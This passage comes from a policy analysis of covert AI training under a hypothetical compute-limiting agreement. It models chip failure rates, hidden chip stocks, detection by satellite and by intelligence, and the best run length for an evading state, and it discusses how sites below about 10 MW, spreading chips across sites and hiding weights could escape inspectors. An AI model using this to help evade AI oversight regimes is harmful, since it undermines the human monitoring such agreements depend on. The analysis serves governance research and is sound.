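On the other hand, the log would not include any chips that Meta replaced during planned maintenance or rejected before the run. The true d for this cluster was probably below 0.09, but the log is not enough to prove it.

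### Newer clusters

That later run used about 32,000 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight chips per server, this is 0.10 interruptions per chip-year from all causes (the figure for Llama 3 was 0.17). Memory faults caused 22.9% of these interruptions and faulty processors 7.4%, which together give 0.03 per chip-year. Adding faults in devices on the servers' internal connections would raise this to 0.05, but only some of those devices were AI chips.

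Nearly all the improvement in chip faults came from the processors, whose fault rate fell from 0.06 to below 0.01. Salpekar and colleagues credit earlier work on specific faults and "aggressive isolation" of faulty chips. A covert programme loses any isolated chip it cannot repair, so d may have fallen less than the interruption rate.

Lablup studied 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for 55 days in 2025 and recorded 17 failures. Ten came with an error code from the chip, a rate of 0.13 per chip-year, which is higher than in either Meta run, but the listed remedy for all ten is a restart, reset or reboot. The sample also covers only 76 chip-years, in which even a d of 0.05 would produce only about four dead chips.

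A longer record comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed 855 days of logs from 848 A40 and A100 chips, which belong to the generation before the H100. The logs contain 63,253 errors, but serious memory faults affected very few chips:

- six had uncorrectable errors
- four could not replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one
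- four had errors that spread beyond the affected program

If these were 14 different chips and the operators replaced them all, memory faults removed 0.7% of the stock a year. This figure excludes other causes of failure, and the chips were busy only about half the time, less than they would be in a training run. Most of the first two kinds of fault appeared while the operators were still testing the system. A state that tested its chips before an agreement took effect could therefore discard many of the weak ones while it could still replace them.

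Newer chips may be less durable than older ones. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

Some published failure rates are far higher. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failures of 2–5% a month, many of which needed repair by the supplier. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of chips whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, which is 37% a year. But both rates cover all hardware failures, including cables, power supplies and faults that technicians can fix, so using either as d would greatly exaggerate the loss of chips.

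### Two supercomputers with the same chip

The records above cover less than three years. Two American supercomputers, Blue Waters and Titan, ran for much longer on the same Nvidia chip, the K20X, and had very different results.

Blue Waters had 4,228 of these chips. Bode, King and colleagues report in *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability* that operators replaced 123 of them in about eight years, or less than 0.4% a year. About a third of chip failures required a replacement, and a reboot fixed the rest. Operators can easily mistake a temporary fault for a dead part. At first they replaced every one of the machine's ordinary processors that failed, but later tests showed that only 140 of 1,525 faults came from broken processors.

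Titan had 18,688 K20X chips and ran well for its first two and a half years. Failures then rose until the machine was losing 12 chips a day, or 23% a year. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, attributes this to a manufacturing fault on the card that carries the chip, made worse by heat. By July 2017 the operators had replaced 9,500 chips, some of them before they failed. They could not replace the rest because Nvidia had stopped making the part. The paper puts later failures at five a day among the 9,188 old chips and one a day among the new ones, or 20% and 4% a year.

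Most of the Blue Waters chips came from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's. A low failure rate at one site therefore does not guarantee a low rate at another, and a defect can stay hidden for years before it affects much of the stock. A covert programme with a single model of chip would face the same risk, without a manufacturer to help.

Titan is also the source of a high estimate of d. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that computing hardware fails at a rate of 0.3 a year, because Titan's chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That average seems to leave out the chips that never failed. *SSH-Net* (2026), which uses a cleaned version of Titan's records to test a method of predicting failures, counts recorded failures in 4,220 of 19,319 chips, or 22%, over nearly seven years. At a rate of 0.3 a year, 45% would have failed within two years.

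### Do most chips break after five years?

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) co-wrote the draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. He expects hidden chips to burn out over time but says his team knows of no good estimates of how long this takes. A commenter in an online discussion of the AI 2040 proposals assumed that most chips break after about five years of use.

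Half of a stock would fail within five years if d held steady at 0.14. Only Titan's older chips failed at a higher rate. At the Llama 3 rate of 0.09, which probably overstates permanent failures, 64% would still work after five years, and at 0.03, 86% would. The records fit Scher's caution much better than the commenter's assumption, although none of them follows a large number of H100s or newer chips for close to five years.

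The five-year figure may come from business practice. *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (2025) spreads the carbon emissions from making a chip over a life of five years, which it calls typical for data-centre equipment. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity and space. According to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), data centres plan to phase out many of their chips after about three years. By March 2026, a used V100 sold for $60, 99.4% below its original price, and a used A100 for $1,900. A cluster built from old V100s for the same study could run a language model with 70 billion weights.

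Public institutions keep their chips longer. Chips in the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work for five or six years and less demanding work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Both examples show that many chips remain useful long after companies would have replaced them, though neither shows how many broke. A covert programme could not switch to newer chips, so it would have good reason to keep using old ones.

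### How much a shrinking stock can compute

If chips fail at a constant rate d, a fraction e^(−dt) of the original stock still works after t years. Adding up the work of the surviving chips over a run of L years gives the output in chip-years per original chip:

output = (1 − e^(−dL))/d

With no failures, the output would be L. The table uses a moderate failure rate of 0.05, a rate of 0.09 from the Llama 3 log, counting every chip interruption as a permanent failure, and a rate of 0.2 for Titan's older chips.

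| Attrition rate d | One-year run | Three-year run | Five-year run | Chips left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 2.79 | 4.42 | 78% |
| 0.09 | 0.96 | 2.63 | 4.03 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 2.26 | 3.16 | 37% |

Output falls by much less than the stock does, because most chips work for a good part of the run before they fail. At an attrition rate of 0.09 a year, a programme loses 36% of its chips in five years but only 19% of its computation. Attrition also limits total output, however long the run, to 1/d chip-years per original chip, where d is the annual attrition rate. That limit is 11 chip-years at 0.09 and five at 0.2.

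For the three-year run on 100,000 H100s in the first section, attrition reduces the total from 3.75 × 10²⁷ FLOP to 3.3 × 10²⁷ at an annual rate of 0.09, and to 2.8 × 10²⁷ at 0.2. Even the higher rate lowers the total only about as much as a fall in utilisation from 40% to 30% would.

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but Titan's was not constant. If half the stock fails within five years at a constant rate, a three-year run yields 2.45 chip-years per chip. If the chips instead work well for three years and then fail quickly, the same run yields almost three. So even if the commenter's five-year figure is right, attrition might do little to prevent a run of two or three years.

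### Spares, repair and cooling

A large programme can lose more output to temporary failures than to dead chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would suffer a failure every 18 minutes. If the whole run stopped for ten minutes each time, it would spend 44% of its time training. Their method raises the share to 80% by dividing the chips into groups, so that the other groups keep training while one recovers. Permanent failures at a rate of 0.09 would reduce the output of a one-year run by 4%. With about 32,000 chips, Meta lost only 3–5% of training time, even with the ordinary method of stopping the whole run. These stoppages reduce utilisation and are not part of d.

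Operators often keep spares so that a run can resume quickly. Lablup's cluster reserved three of its 63 servers, and Cui and colleagues project that large systems would need 5–20% more chips than a job uses, mainly to cover chips temporarily out of service. A covert programme would have to take its spares from the same hidden stock, so the spares would shorten stoppages without adding computation. A training method that can continue with fewer chips needs fewer spares.

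The ability to repair servers matters more. AI servers usually hold eight chips, and operators tend to remove the whole server when one of them fails. If a programme abandoned each server after its first dead chip, a chip failure rate of 0.03 a year would become a loss rate of 0.24. If its technicians could combine working parts from broken servers, the loss would stay much closer to 0.03. When the manufacturer of Blue Waters stopped stocking parts, the operators did something similar with complete racks that other customers had retired. But the BlueLM team found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair.

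Better cooling should also help, at least with some defects. On Titan, chips near the top of a cabinet, where it was hotter, failed sooner and more often. Lighter use may help less. Bode and colleagues found that the failure rate on Blue Waters stayed nearly flat after use of its chips dropped in 2020, and concluded that age, not workload, caused the failures.

Running chips more slowly keeps them cooler but reduces how much computation each one does. At an attrition rate of 0.09, slowing every chip by 10% throughout a three-year run would increase total output only if it prevented more than four fifths of the failures.

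## Estimates of hidden chips and of the chance of discovery

How much a covert programme can compute depends on how many chips it starts with and whether anyone finds it before the run ends. There are no direct data on either, because no agreement to limit AI training exists yet. The published figures are expert guesses or come from models that depend on them. The closest real evidence comes from chip smuggling and secret nuclear plants.

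### How many chips could stay hidden

Aaron Scher's draft agreement would bring nearly all AI chips under monitoring. He guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape it, but says nobody knows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so his guess is 0.06% to 3% of the total. It covers all the chips inspectors would miss, and a single covert programme might have only some of them. The top of the range is 50 times the bottom, whereas a three-year run yields only 12 times as much computation as a three-month run on the same chips.

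A more detailed estimate accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. It estimates that China could divert chips amounting to between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts a year before an agreement, and that both its diversion effort and American enforcement are competent.

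The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so that range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for detection. The scenario's covert programme has only about 500,000, or 0.25% of the world total.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5%, slightly above the top of the group's range. It reports the group's calculation that a programme with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That estimate is for a whole research effort, not a single training run.

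The number of hidden chips also depends heavily on when an agreement begins. The same 0.1–1.4% of the chips operating at the end of 2025 would be only 16,000 to 224,000 chips. Enforcement might also be less competent than the estimate assumes. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast about it, the scenario's authors see only a 5–20% chance that anything like their plan will happen.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate on ownership records instead. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in its data to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

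Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, though it was looking just for large sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI expects some data centres to be too obscure to appear in news stories or existing databases, and thinks that sites below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

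### Chips smuggled to China

Smuggling shows how many chips can leave legal channels when demand is strong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get 530,000. Two large cases make up almost 90% of the 282,000, and courts have not yet tested many of the allegations. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell and got 700,000. The two results are close, but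 the upper end of each range is roughly ten times the lower end, so their agreement is weak support for either estimate.

The smuggled chips amount to about 3% of the world stock, more than twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range. But the smugglers faced easier conditions than a covert programme would. The export controls were American, and reselling the chips is legal inside China. If China joined an agreement, its government would have to help find such chips. Many buyers were ordinary companies with no need to hide the chips from Chinese officials. The estimate shows that several hundred thousand chips can escape suppliers' control, but not that a state could keep that many hidden from inspectors.

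| What the figure counts | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All chips that would escape an agreement | 10,000 to 500,000 | One expert's guess |
| Chips that a Chinese effort could divert, if the world had 200 million | 200,000 to 2.8 million | Model and judgement |
| Covert programme in the *AI 2040* scenario | 500,000 | Assumption |
| Chips that investigators could not trace to an owner | About 1 million | Ownership records and judgement |
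| Chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Reported cases and a model |

Most of these figures are consistent with a hidden stock in the low hundreds of thousands of chips. A million or more seems plausible only if the agreement comes late, when the world has many more chips, or if enforcement is poor.

### How visible a data centre is

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as one of several independent checks for future AI agreements. Large sites are recognisable mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites drawing more than about 10 MW, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Because the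 threshold is a level of power, it would correspond to more than 10,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were more efficient.

The 10 MW figure comes from a single test of a program Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program identified every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish a threshold, and nobody had tried to hide these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge both limits, and note that intelligence agencies may have abilities not described in public research.

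There are also far more data centres that a smaller site could be mistaken for. One estimate puts the worldwide number above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325, which is probably an undercount, and the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW, but could hardly visit every site above 0.1 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state actively hides a site, inspectors cannot rule out one as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider 100,000 difficult to conceal. Finding such a site would depend more on whistleblowers, intelligence sources, sales records and building permits. These are also less useful for smaller sites, because fewer people work there and fewer outsiders notice them.

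These findings suggest that the chance of discovery rises with the size of the stock of hidden chips. A programme at the bottom of Scher's range would be near the limit of what satellites can find, while one at the top would need about 500 MW, as much as the largest American cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how long it would take to find either.

### Turning a chance into a yearly rate

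The run-length model needs a detection rate h, the continuous yearly rate at which inspectors or intelligence agencies find a covert programme. If h is constant, the chance of discovery within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−ht)

Rearranging gives the rate that corresponds to any stated chance:

h = −ln(1 − P)/t

The few published judgements of the chance of discovery don't specify the period, t. One participant in an online discussion of *AI 2040* thought espionage was over 70% likely to uncover a covert programme, but didn't say over what period. That judgement assumed an even stricter agreement, which dismantled the production of AI chips. The table shows how much the period matters.

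| A 70% chance of discovery within | Detection rate h | Chance of surviving one year | Chance of surviving three years | Average time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.12 | 89% | 70% | 8.3 years |
| Five years | 0.24 | 79% | 49% | 4.2 years |
| Two years | 0.60 | 55% | 17% | 1.7 years |

A programme that faces a 70% chance of discovery over ten years would probably finish a three-year run, but one that faces the same chance over two years would probably be discovered first.

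When several detection methods work independently, their discovery rates add. If satellites would find a site at a rate of 0.1 a year and informants at 0.2, the combined rate is 0.3. Adding a weak method to a strong one therefore always raises the combined rate, but only slightly.

A constant rate is a simplification, because the risk of discovery may be greatest at the start, when the programme is acquiring chips and inspectors are comparing sales records with declared stocks. The risk could rise again later. A member of the AI Futures Project expects improved lie detectors and monitoring technology to make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert programme exists, and thinks discovery would be very likely even without them, though less certain.

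When the detection rate h is uncertain, using a single average rate makes long runs look riskier than they are. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.12 or 0.60. The average, 0.36, would give a 34% chance of surviving three years, but the true chance is 43%, the average of the two survival chances in the table. A programme that survives three years is also more likely to be hard to find, so its expected detection rate from then on falls to 0.21.

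Discovery also may not end a run at once. In the largest smuggling case that Epoch AI examined, the American government put a hold on shipments to the suspected buyer long before the public indictment. Governments may want unambiguous evidence before they act, and then need time to agree on a response. With h at 0.60 and a six-month delay between discovery and action, a one-year run has a 74% chance of finishing, compared with 55% if action is immediate. For planning a run, h should count only discoveries that lead someone to stop it.

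### How long secret nuclear sites lasted

Secret nuclear plants provide a rough check on these rates. The table gives approximate dates for five well-known cases.

| Site or programme | Work began | How outsiders learned of it | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment | About 1982 | Inspectors uncovered it in 1991 | 9 |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | About 2001 | Israel identified and bombed it in 2007 | 6 |
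| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 or 2001 | An exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002 | 1–2 |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | Western governments announced it in 2009 | 2–3 |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | 2009 | North Korea showed it to American visitors in 2010 | 1.5 |

If the discovery rate h is constant, its best estimate is the number of discoveries divided by the total time the sites stayed hidden. North Korea revealed its own plant, so that case adds hidden time but no discovery. Four discoveries in about 20.5 years give a rate of 0.20 per year, which means an 82% chance of staying hidden for one year and a 55% chance for three. With only four discoveries, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 per year.

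The sample is also biased because it omits any plant that nobody ever found, which makes the estimated chance of discovery too high. But governments often know about a site before the public does. American officials said in 2009 that they had been watching Fordow for several years, so the table overstates how long it was secret from them. Iraq's programme came to light only after a lost war gave inspectors unusual powers, and it might have lasted longer without that war.

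It is hard to say whether a hidden data centre would be easier or harder to find than a nuclear plant. Nuclear work uses unusual materials and can leave radioactive traces, while a small data centre looks much like other commercial buildings. But AI chips come from very few manufacturers, and an agreement would give inspectors those companies' records.

The smuggling study offers another, weaker comparison. Epoch AI assumes that investigators or journalists have detected about 25% of the diverted computing power, with a range of 10–80% (a footnote gives 10–60%). It did not measure the 25% but chose it partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Most of the diverted chips left legal channels in 2025, so by the time of the study in April 2026 the average chip had been at risk of discovery for roughly a year. On that basis, 25% corresponds to a discovery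 rate of 0.29 per year, and the 10–80% range corresponds to rates of 0.11 to 1.6.

A central value of 0.2 to 0.3 is therefore reasonable for a large programme, and both 0.12 and 0.60 remain plausible.

### Holding chips and running them

Some of the risk comes from having the chips at all, and the rest from training on them. While a run is under way, the detection rate is the sum of the two:

h = h_hold + h_run

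While the chips are idle, only h_hold applies, so the split matters to a programme deciding whether to wait for better methods. Suppose h is 0.24 during training, and the programme keeps its chips idle for two years before training for one. If all the risk comes from running the chips, waiting adds none, and the programme has a 79% chance of finishing undiscovered. The chance falls to 62% if half the risk comes from holding the chips, and to 49% if all of it does.

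No study has measured the split, but the ways of finding a site give some indication. Sales records can reveal that chips are missing whether or not anyone is using them. The people who bought, moved or installed the chips could talk at any time. Satellite images show a building and its cooling equipment even when the chips are off, but electricity use and waste heat appear mainly when the chips are running.

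Training also requires skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to progress at the frontier. Inspectors could discover a covert programme by checking what those people are working on. A programme that waits for better methods may face some of this risk before the run begins, because it may need researchers to develop them. These checks will become less informative as AI takes over more of the research.

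The nuclear cases suggest that the risk of discovery before operation can be large. Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar were all discovered before they started operating. But their builders had to construct whole plants, whereas a state could already own a data centre and the chips in it when an agreement began. The risk might be greatest when the state first left them out of its declaration, and h_hold might fall after that.

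For a programme large enough to show up on satellite images, holding the chips probably accounts for at least half of the total risk of discovery. A smaller programme's secrecy would depend mainly on the people involved keeping quiet, and most of them would know about the chips before training began.

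## The best run length for a covert programme

A state that trains in secret gains better methods by waiting, but not better chips, so it has less reason than a company to delay a run. However, the risks of discovery and chip failure are reasons to keep the run short.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), MIRI researcher Rahman comes closest to working out how this affects the best run length. Rahman uses the formula from Sevilla and colleagues, but replaces today's growth rates with ones that might persist under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues: 6% a year for hardware, 50% for algorithms and 3% for investment. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress completely, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. The three growth rates add up to 0.49 as continuous rates, which makes the longest worthwhile run 740 days, compared with the 4.5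 months Rahman gets with current growth rates.

The limit for a programme that cannot buy chips should be calculated without growth in hardware and investment. Leaving these out raises Rahman's limit from two years to two and a half. Rahman also expects the risk of discovery to push evaders towards shorter runs, but does not quantify the effect. No published version of the model seems to include a discovery rate or an attrition rate. The formula derived below adds both to the model by Sevilla and colleagues. This extension is original to this report, and its results are only as reliable as the assumed rates.

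### Deriving the formula

A programme has a fixed stock of chips and must finish by date T. It starts at T − L with the best method available that day, and keeps that method until the end. Its chips fail at rate d, but only while they are running. Outsiders find the programme at rate h, again only while it is running, and if they find it, it loses everything. Its expected effective compute, per original chip, is the product of three terms:

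- e^(g_S(T − L)), the efficiency of the method on the start date
- e^(−hL), the chance that the run finishes undiscovered
- (1 − e^(−dL))/d, the chip-years of work from a shrinking stock

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln V = g_S T − (g_S + h)L + ln(1 − e^(−dL)) − ln d

Differentiating with respect to L and setting the result to zero gives

d e^(−dL)/(1 − e^(−dL)) = g_S + h

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(dL) simplifies the left side:

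d/(e^(dL) − 1) = g_S + h

The left side is the proportional gain in computation from making the run slightly longer, and it falls as the run grows. The right side is the proportional loss from using an older method and running a greater risk of discovery. Solving for L gives the best run length:

L = (1/d) ln(1 + d/(g_S + h))

As in the basic model, the best run length does not depend on the size of the stock or the deadline, unless the deadline is less than L away. In that case, the programme should start at once.

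For realistic failure rates, the formula is very close to 1/(g_S + h + d/2). The attrition rate d is halved because a chip that fails during the run has, on average, already done about half its work.

If chips never fail, the best run length is exactly 1/(g_S + h) for a covert programme and 1/(g_S + g_H) for an open developer. The two are equal when h = g_H, meaning the risk of discovery grows as fast as chips on the open market improve. A covert programme should train for longer than an open developer if h is lower than g_H, and for less time if it is higher.

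The table uses Epoch AI's central rates, with algorithms improving threefold a year. The attrition rate of 0.09 comes from the Llama 3 log and is probably too high.

| Situation | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Open developer, chips improving 1.35-fold a year | 8.6 months |
| Fixed stock, no failures, no risk of discovery | 10.9 months |
| Fixed stock, d = 0.09, no risk of discovery | 10.5 months |
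| Fixed stock, d = 0.09, h = 0.1 | 9.7 months |
| Fixed stock, d = 0.09, h = 0.3 | 8.3 months |
| Fixed stock, d = 0.09, h = 0.6 | 6.9 months |
| Fixed stock, d = 0.09, h = 1 | 5.6 months |

Losing access to better chips lengthens the best run by a little over two months. Sevilla and colleagues mention that broken hardware shortens the best run but give no figure. An attrition rate of 0.09 shortens it by only about two weeks, and the rate of 0.2 for Titan's older chips shortens it by about a month.

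Discovery matters more. With failures included, the best covert and open runs are equally long at h = 0.26, or a 23% chance of discovery in a year of training. The nuclear and smuggling cases suggested a total rate of 0.2 to 0.3 for a large programme. If all of that risk came from running the chips, the best covert run would last between 8.3 and 8.9 months, almost the same as the open developer's 8.6. This is a coincidence, because the rate at which states uncover secret sites is similar to the rate at which chips improve but unrelated to it.

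Uncertainty about algorithmic progress affects the best run length more than uncertainty about discovery does. As h rises across its plausible range, from 0.12 to 0.60, the best length falls from 9.5 to 6.9 months. With h fixed at 0.3, the best length is 4.5 months if algorithms improve tenfold a year and 16 months if they improve 1.5-fold.

### When an agreement slows algorithms

An agreement strict enough to make a state hide its chips would probably also slow research. The next table therefore keeps d at 0.09 and shows the best run length at two lower rates of algorithmic progress. Rahman assumes the higher of the two.

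| Discovery rate h | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year | Algorithms improve 1.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 months | 54 months |
| 0.1 | 22 months | 37 months |
| 0.3 | 16 months | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 11 months | 15 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 10 months |

If algorithms improve only 1.2-fold a year, the best run lasts about 3.1 years at a discovery rate of 0.1 and 1.9 years at 0.3. Waiting for a better method gains little, so the programme can use its chips for most of the time available. The discovery rate also matters much more than when algorithms improve faster, because it is no longer small compared with the rate of algorithmic progress.

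Slower algorithmic progress also makes long runs much less wasteful. At h = 0.3, a three-year run gets 16% of the maximum expected compute if algorithms improve threefold a year, but 89% if they improve 1.2-fold a year.

Slower research reduces the effective compute a covert programme can expect, even though it makes the best run longer. Suppose that the deadline is five years away and h is 0.3. With threefold progress, the best plan yields an expected 62 chip-years of effective compute per original chip, measured in terms of today's methods. With 1.2-fold progress, the run lasts almost three times as long but yields an expected 1.7 chip-years, about a thirty-sixth as much.

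It is uncertain how far an agreement could slow algorithmic progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, and derive that AI's time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete, must grow in proportion to compute. They call their experimental evidence for this limited. If this held for an isolated programme, a frozen stock of chips would eventually halt the programme's own research. With no algorithmic progress, the best run lasts 2.9 years at h = 0.3. The programme then has no reason to wait, and it stops only when further training is no longer worth the added risk.

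Some evidence points the other way. In its newsletter on software progress, Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data was responsible. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, trained under American export controls. Its final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale.

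A covert programme might have enough compute for experiments, since a stock of 100,000 chips could supply 2.8 million chip-hours in 28 hours. It could be limited more by people, because a secret programme cannot recruit freely.

### Methods from outside

A covert programme can use methods developed elsewhere, so g_S in the formula is the rate at which better methods become available to it from any source, including published research and theft. According to a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post accompanying the *AI 2040* scenario, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". The scenario's governments therefore try to get most of their progress from more compute while holding back new algorithms.

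Whether public methods would help a covert programme depends partly on how much compute it has, since the largest past gains came from methods that work best at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to estimate that, if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

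A doubling time of 13 months is a rate of 0.64 per year. With d at 0.09 and h at 0.3, the best run would last about a year. The future rate may be even lower, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, which a covert programme would already have.

A covert programme would be smaller than its rivals but still large. A run of 8.3 months on 100,000 H100s would use almost 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any run whose size is publicly known. Existing methods that need large scale would work very well for such a programme. It is less certain how well new methods would work, and that depends partly on the design of the agreement.

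The draft by Scher and colleagues would limit run size, so no lawful developer could test a method at the scale of the covert run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that a method whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers might not recognise it. The covert programme would have to do its own large experiments, using chips it could otherwise use for the run. Forethought concludes that a cap on run size might work better than people have assumed, with less need to restrict research. Such a cap would probably make g_S low and the best covert run long.

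In *AI 2040*, by contrast, the largest lawful runs grow to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Forethought expects this growth to make new methods easier to notice, which would make it harder to hold algorithms back. Some of these methods would reach a covert programme, but it could not use them at the scale they were developed for. The scenario's 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, about 1/16,000 of the largest lawful run. The programme would get the full benefit of methods that work at any scale and less from the rest. Its g_S would be between the two extremes, and a best length of about one to two years seems more likely than eight months or three years.

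Methods that appear during the run are useful too if the programme can adopt them. If it can adopt half of all gains, the best run length at h = 0.3 rises from 8.3 to 10.4 months with threefold progress, and from 1.9 to 2.1 years with 1.2-fold progress, where there is not much to adopt.

### Changing the other assumptions

The table shows how the result depends on the programme's circumstances and aims. Every row starts from d = 0.09 and h = 0.3 and changes one assumption.

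| Assumption | Best length, threefold progress | Best length, 1.2-fold progress |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 8.3 months | 1.9 years |
| All the risk comes from holding chips | 10.5 months | 4.5 years |
| Chips fail in storage as fast as in use | 8.9 months | 2.3 years |
| Smuggling increases the stock by 20% a year | 8.1 months | 1.8 years |
| A discovered programme keeps its partly trained model | 9.3 months | 2.9 years |
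| The state values capability, which rises with the logarithm of compute | 4.8 months | 0.6 years |

With threefold progress, the best run length stays between eight and eleven months under every change except the last. With slow progress, it varies more than sevenfold, and depends most on where the risk of discovery comes from and what the state wants.

**Holding chips.** If outsiders are as likely to find idle chips as working ones, h drops out of the formula. The programme must keep its chips hidden until the deadline however long it trains, so its chance of surviving is always e^(−hT). The risk of discovery lowers the expected return but gives the programme no reason to train for less time. Removing h adds about two months to the best run with threefold progress, and two and a half years with 1.2-fold progress if the deadline is far enough away to allow it.

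The real split is probably in between. Maintenance, for example, adds to the risk of running the chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that if a programme spreads its chips over many sites, any technician who visits one could report it. If the total rate is 0.3 and half of it comes from running the chips, the best run lengths are 9.3 months and 2.7 years.

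Maintenance reduces one of the two main dangers but increases the other, since a programme that repairs its servers loses fewer chips but involves more people. Because attrition counts at about half its rate, cutting d by 0.10 justifies raising h by at most about 0.05.

Rahman also points out that a larger operation is more visible. A programme could reach the same amount of compute with fewer chips over a longer period. If the detection rate is proportional to the number of chips in use, running 50,000 chips for two years carries the same risk of detection as running 100,000 for one. The larger run is then the better choice, because it can start later and use better methods. The smaller, longer run is safer only if the detection rate rises faster than the number of chips, as it might once a site is large enough for satellites to recognise.

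**Ageing in storage.** The base case assumes that idle chips do not wear out. On Blue Waters, however, failures seemed to depend on age more than on workload. If chips fail at the same rate in storage, waiting costs the programme some of its stock, and the best length becomes

L = −(1/d) ln(1 − d/(g_S + h))

Chip failures shorten the best run length if they happen only during use, but lengthen it if they would happen anyway, because the programme should use the chips before it loses them. The difference is small unless algorithms improve slowly.

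Smuggling might still bring the programme some newer chips. Suppose that these more than replace the chips that fail, so that the stock's total speed grows at a net rate k, and that the programme can add them during the run. The run's output is then proportional to (1 − e^(−kL))/k, the same expression as for a shrinking stock, with k in place of d. Growth therefore shortens the best run as much as attrition at the same rate does. A longer run has to start earlier, when the stock was smaller, so the extra months add less.

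If the programme cannot add chips mid-run, the denominator includes k as well as g_S and h, much as it includes g_H for an open developer. Ignoring failures, growth of 20% a year would then cut the best length to 7.6 months with threefold progress and to 1.5 years with 1.2-fold progress. Either way, smuggling affects the length of the run less than the amount of computation. Five years of growth at 20% would leave the programme with two and a half times as many H100-equivalents.

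**Partial success.** Discovery may not destroy everything. The weights of a half-trained model are a file, which is far easier to hide than a data centre. If inspectors can stop the run but not recover the weights, discovery has the same effect as the failure of every chip at once, and the best length is

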